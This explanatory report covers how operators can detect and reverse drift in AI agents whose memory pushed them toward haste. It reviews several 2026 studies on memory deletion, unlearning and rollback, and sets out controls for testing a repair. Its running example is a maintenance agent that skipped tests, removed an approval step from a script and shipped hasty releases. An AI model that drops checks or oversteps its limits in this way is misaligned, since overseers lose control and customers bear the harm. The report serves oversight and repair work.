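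The ratio is uncertain because all three scores vary by chance. With one run of 100 dilemmas for each score, the 95% range around 0.44 is roughly 0.23 to 0.65, and five runs of each narrow it to about 0.35 to 0.53. Comparing the choices dilemma by dilemma also helps, because an agent that used to choose speed for typing errors and now chooses it for database changes could have the same total as before without having recovered.

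### Restoring the self-description but keeping the memory

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) measured how much drift remained after a partial repair. It divides an agent into five changeable layers: its pretraining, its later alignment training, its self-description, its memory, and any further changes to its weights. A change in one layer can spread to others. For example, an agent with an edited self-description may form different memories, and those memories remain even if someone later restores the description. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

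The experiment used an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful, ask clarifying questions and not overlook important uncertainty for the sake of speed. The edited version told it to be concise and decisive and to use few caveats. Under the edited description, the agent handled five requests from a user who wanted fast answers and rewarded people who moved quickly, and it chose what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description, kept the memory and gave the agent five tasks, such as deciding whether to deploy a fix that engineers had only briefly tested. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 1 to 7.

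| Condition | Concise, decisive style | Bias toward action | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

For the style score, the residual drift is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the bias toward action and 0.94 for awareness of uncertainty, so the result depends on which trait the judge scores.

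The tasks require a choice between speed and care, much as the probe set does, and involve no attacker. However, the evidence comes from one small model, five tasks and another model's judgment. Tallam also never removed the memory, so the experiment measures what happens when an operator repairs the visible description and overlooks the entries. Some of the remaining shift may not be a fault, because the memory held a user's explicit requests for quick answers and the agent may have been right to honor them. A run with the same five requests and the original description throughout would have shown how much of the shift the requests could produce on their own.

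Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no model as judge. The pilot measured how far each response had moved in meaning from the response under the original description without memory. After Tallam restored the description, an average of 78% of that distance remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the memory consisted of 50 neutral technical questions and answers unrelated to speed, so the remaining distance could come from the extra text alone. The distance also doesn't show whether a response has become hastier or just different. Tallam acknowledges that no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory, and plans a larger study with that condition and another with neutral filler of equal length.

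### Erasing a skill

Removing text from memory worked much better in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for thirty hours without giving them a task. Every hour, the software reset the island and each agent's context but kept its memory files. The agents built towers, invented sports and recorded what they learned. The researchers then gave them four measurable goals, such as building as many five-block towers as possible in an hour.

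The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers. Most of the agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files and compared the edited agent with an intact copy, in five runs on each goal. The edited agent built two towers on average, while the intact copy built six. Their scores on the other three goals did not differ significantly. Five runs may be too few to detect a moderate change, but the difference in towers is large, and two is the number an agent can build without the technique.

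Another agent had recorded a false belief that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them instead. Erasing that belief significantly improved its score for the tallest tower. This case is closer to a changed priority, because the entry had led the agent to prefer a worse method. In another case, Cloos and colleagues erased the technique of jumping before a throw. The agent then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point, but it got more objects up there in total, probably because it went back to carrying them. Removing text about one narrow skill can therefore have side effects.

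The agents wrote these notes themselves, without an attacker, so the result is relevant to ordinary drift. Still, a skill is probably easier to isolate than a priority. A search can find every note about a rock technique because each one has to mention the rock, whereas a note that encourages haste may mention neither haste nor testing. The agent also needs the information to use the technique. Only 2 of the 13 comparison agents without memories built more than two towers within the hour. Any model already knows how to skip a test, and its memory only makes that choice more likely. Many small influences can combine to do this, and those that remain after a deletion still have an effect. Finally, the hourly reset removed everything the agents had built, while a maintenance agent's altered scripts and settings stay in place.

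### Deleting the record from a running agent

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei et al., 2026) defines successful forgetting as behaving like a twin agent that never observed the item. In the paper's tests, an item such as a home address entered the session through memory or a tool result, and the agent then used it in answers, summaries and plans. When the researchers deleted the stored record while the session continued, the agents still revealed or used the item in 86 to 100% of episodes, exactly as often as when the researchers did nothing. The text was still in the model's context, and the agent had already copied it into other text.

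In one of their tests, the agent chose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had withdrawn an earlier wish to avoid one of them. The table shows how often the agent still avoided that provider. The last column applies the residual drift formula to these rates, with a rerun of the whole session without the preference as the target.

| Repair | Still avoided the provider | Residual drift |
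|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| Delete the stored record | 100% | 1 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% | 1 |
| Remove the source text, keep summaries and plans | 80% | 0.71 |
| Replay from just before the preference | 32% | 0 |
| Rerun the whole session without it | 32% | 0 |

The agents never mentioned the withdrawn preference in this test, so someone searching their answers for it would have judged every repair in the table successful. Removing the source text helped little because the agents had paraphrased the preference in their own summaries. In a variant, the researchers added the provider's brand name to a list of words to erase from the whole session, including the summaries, and the rate fell to 35%, close to the target. As with the rock technique, erasing text works if the operator knows what to look for and removes every copy.

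Yao and colleagues also prove how much an exact repair has to recompute. If a session has T steps and the item enters at step τ, the steps before τ are the same with or without the item, so the operator can keep them. Everything from step τ on might depend on the item, so without a way to trace its influence, the operator has to redo T − τ + 1 steps. If each of the maintenance agent's sessions counts as one step, undoing an entry from session 8 at session 80 means replaying 73 sessions. In the experiments, where the item usually came late, replay recomputed about 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full rerun. Part of that saving was possible because the researchers' software had information about which later turns were unrelated to the item.

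The proof assumes that removing the item would have left all other later inputs unchanged, and that the agent has done nothing irreversible. Neither assumption holds for the maintenance agent, because its user praised shortcuts that the replayed agent may never take, and its hasty releases have already reached customers. The experiments used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single known preference, so the rates won't carry over. But deleting an entry leaves behind text the agent derived from it, whether or not an attacker wrote the entry.

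### Asking the agent to forget

An ordinary user may have no access to the memory files and can only ask the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark that tests whether agents do forget when asked. It has 50 long conversations with 135 requests to forget things such as a single fact, everything about the user's health, or a conclusion that follows from other facts. The researchers tested six memory systems with up to three models, as well as models that simply read the whole conversation.

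No setup fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests to forget (two out of 135). To satisfy a request, the agent has to withhold the item under direct questions and five kinds of attack, retain three unrelated facts and, in most cases, still be able to learn a similar fact later. Scores on the separate requirements were higher but still low. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the memory system Mem0 remembered 90% of the target facts when not asked to forget them, and forgot only 8.5% when asked. LangMem forgot 38% but kept only 20% of the unrelated facts. Most of the systems have no procedure for acting on a request to forget, so they store it like any other message.

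Each conversation in BEMULA has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version. Without this comparison, a system that had never stored the fact would appear to have forgotten it. The same check is useful for priorities. An operator who wants to show that a repair removed a preference for speed should first run an unrepaired copy on the same dilemmas and confirm that it shows the preference.

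These tests measure recall, and an operator who can edit the files doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But requests that covered a whole category of information were among the hardest in the benchmark, and "stop favoring speed" is at least as broad. The agent may respond to such a request by adding a new instruction, which changes its answers but leaves every old entry in the store.

### Repairs that follow the descendants

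With access to the store and its lineage, an operator can remove an entry together with whatever the agent derived from it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call the derived items the dependency closure:

closure(F) = all derived items that a chain of links connects to at least one entry in F

Deleting the entries to be forgotten and everything derived from them would also remove summaries based mainly on harmless entries. The paper's procedure therefore uses reference counting, which lowers an item's count whenever one of its links disappears and deletes the item only when the count reaches zero. It also marks affected reflections as outdated.

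Reference counting suits facts better than priorities. Suppose the agent derived entry B from entry A and two similar notes. Deleting A lowers B's count from three to two, so by the count alone B would survive. If B stated a fact that the other two notes confirm, keeping it would be correct. But if those notes, like A, record praise for shortcuts, B survives because of the same influence the operator is trying to remove. The operator should remove every implicated note before counting references.

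The method also keeps a blocklist of deleted entries, which retrieval checks before it returns anything. This guards against "backflow," in which deleted content gets back into the store. In these experiments the model had learned medical facts in training and could write them into memory again, so the researchers retrained it as well. On one set of exam questions, the accuracy of the memory on forgotten items fell from 78% to 14%. But deleting memories without retraining lowered the agent's overall accuracy on those questions only from 89% to 86%, while doing both lowered it to 73%. The maintenance agent's model never trained on entry B, but the agent could still write B again after reading an old transcript or hearing new praise, and a blocklist of identifiers wouldn't recognize the new copy.

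*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws the invalid entry and all its descendants so that the agent can't use them during the repair. It then tries to rebuild the descendants from the remaining sources, and returns a rebuilt item to the store only if the item and everything it depends on pass a set of checks. It attempts to rebuild only the items whose value justifies the cost. This achieved at least 91% of the successful repairs that attempting everything would have produced, at 57 to 76% of the cost.

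Without such a method, existing memory systems left 70 to 94% of the affected items available to the agent. With it, none stayed available, which follows from withdrawing them all, provided the lineage is complete. Removing just 1% of the links from the lineage left 17.7% of the affected items available. After deletions, the method could rebuild only 22.4% of the candidate descendants on a benchmark of tool use and 5.1% on one of long-term memory, mostly because the rest needed the deleted source. For a drifted priority, the operator would also need a different check that includes the probe set, because a rebuilt checklist can be well formed and useful and still leave out the slow tests.

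### Recovery and relapse after a rollback

A repair may also have to redo actions. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a failed task and a list of memories already identified as faulty. The software traces which claims, plans, tool calls, answers and later memories drew on them. It keeps an affected item if at least one of its sources is unaffected, deletes the faulty memories, and reruns the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

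The experiment used 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks with GPT-4o, a model that is now long out of date. The injected faults were planted errors, outdated entries, another user's memories, and inaccurate summaries. After each successful repair, a new agent received the repaired store and was asked the last question again. The table gives the share of tasks that recovered and, of those, the share in which the new agent failed.

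| Repair | Recovered | Failed again | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories used in the affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Rollback guided by dependencies | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

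The rollback method repaired the most tasks immediately, but it produced fewer lasting repairs than two other methods. Multiplying the share of tasks that recovered by the share of those that stayed correct gives about 63% of all tasks for rollback, 68% when a language model planned the repair, and 78% when the software reran nearly every step.

Most relapses came from outdated entries, where 78.1% of repaired tasks failed again, compared with 15.8% for inaccurate summaries and none for planted errors. The outdated entries remained because an update had failed, and deleting them doesn't supply the missing new entries. Similarly, if consolidation had dropped the maintenance agent's note about an outage, removing A, B and C wouldn't restore the note. Relapse also depended on the model, with rates of 9.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 6.1% for Qwen3.6 27B, although fewer tasks recovered with those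 models in the first place.

The method almost never removed a derived memory. Of the 143 it examined, 141 had at least one source that nobody had identified as faulty, which was enough support under the rule. Because the rule was this lenient, the method kept every harmless memory, but it would also have kept entry B if the operator had identified only A. The recovery rates are weak evidence of how well the method would reverse a drifted priority, because the tasks had correct answers and a known fault caused each failure. The gap between recovering once and staying recovered is more likely to apply to a drifted priority, since a priority has to hold over many sessions.

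### Whether recovery proves the cause

If the score falls after the operator deletes some entries, the suspected entry may still not have caused the drift, because the operator may have deleted the real cause along with it. Suppose the operator suspects entry A, and deletes A and all similar entries, including B. Retrieval may never have returned A, in which case the score fell because the operator deleted B. The operator can check by restoring A without B, because the score will stay low if A has no effect.

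A deletion also shortens the context, which can give the standing instruction more weight or make room for a cautionary note that retrieval used to leave out. The control is to remove the same number of other entries, matched for length and for how they reach the context. The substitute for C, for example, has to be an entry that loads in every session. The control should use several random sets, since any one of them may include something important. In the MemAudit study, random deletions of this kind left the attack about as successful as before.

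Deleting entries typically involves restarting the agent, which clears the running context and any unfinished plans and may load a newer version of the model. Restarting a copy with all its entries in place shows how much of the recovery comes from the restart. The score before the repair should also come from a fresh set of runs, because operators tend to step in just after an unusually bad run, and later runs would probably score better even without the repair.

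For the maintenance agent at session 80, the main tests and their results might look like this:

| Test on a copy of the agent | Expected if A, B and C matter | Result that would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with all entries | About 60 | Near 32, if the restart is enough |
| Remove three comparable entries at random | About 60 | Near 32, if a shorter store is enough |
| Remove A, B and C | 32 | About 60, if they have no effect or other entries can replace them |
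| Put A, B and C back | About 60 | Near 32, if something else changed in the meantime |
| Add A, B and C to a fresh agent | Well above 10 | About 10, if they work only together with other entries |

One run of 100 dilemmas for each version is generally enough to tell a score of 60 from a score of 32. The entries can also be added to a fresh agent, which should have the same build commands as the old one. If the score rises, the entries can produce the preference without the rest of the agent's history, which removal alone can't show.

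An incomplete recovery doesn't rule out the entries as a cause either. The 22 extra speed choices that remain could come from the smooth-release note, the checklist, the altered script, or a cause unrelated to A, B and C. The operator can remove the note, correct the checklist and script, and run the probe set again. If the score falls to about 14, the level justified by the user's instruction about the demo server, those descendants account for most of the 22. If it stays at 32, the operator has to keep looking for the cause.

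As a last control, the operator can run the probe set every five sessions after the repair. A relapse could come from surviving descendants of the removed entries or from a user who still praises shortcuts. To tell which, the operator needs to have several fresh agents work through similar sessions with the same user. If they drift as fast as the repaired agent, cleaning the store again won't help for long, and it makes more sense to change how the agent records praise.

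### What each repair costs

| Repair | What the agent loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, B and C | Useful content in those entries | Descendants and altered files |
| Hide entries for one task at a time | Nothing permanently | The whole store, including the harmful entries |
| Delete entries and their descendants, then rebuild | Descendants it can't rebuild | Copies with no recorded link |
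| Restore a copy from before session 8 | Everything it learned in 73 sessions | Altered files |
| Restore that copy and replay the sessions | Time, computation and perhaps some useful notes | Altered files and reactions to the old behavior |
| Empty the store | Everything it learned | Altered files |

Deletion is the easiest permanent repair, but it also removes the useful parts of A and C. MeClear avoids this loss by hiding memories for one query at a time, but the harmful entries stay in the store. LinEra removes all descendants completely, which suits a leaked door code better than a drifted priority.

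An operator can restore an old copy without knowing which entries are responsible. This is a good choice when the drift started recently or the store contains little of value. In the maintenance agent's case, the first implicated entry dates from session 8, so a rollback that removes it loses almost as much knowledge as a full reset. Replaying the later sessions could recover some of it.

A mixed repair would probably suit this agent best. The operator could rewrite A to say only that the tests are slow, delete B, and change C so that the agent asks before every deployment. The operator can also delete the smooth-release note, but needs to restore the tests to the checklist and the approval step to the script. The user's instruction about the demo server should stay. The operator should keep old versions of all these items in an archive that the agent can't read, because they will be needed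 to put the entries back in a test copy, or to undo the repair if the agent becomes too cautious.
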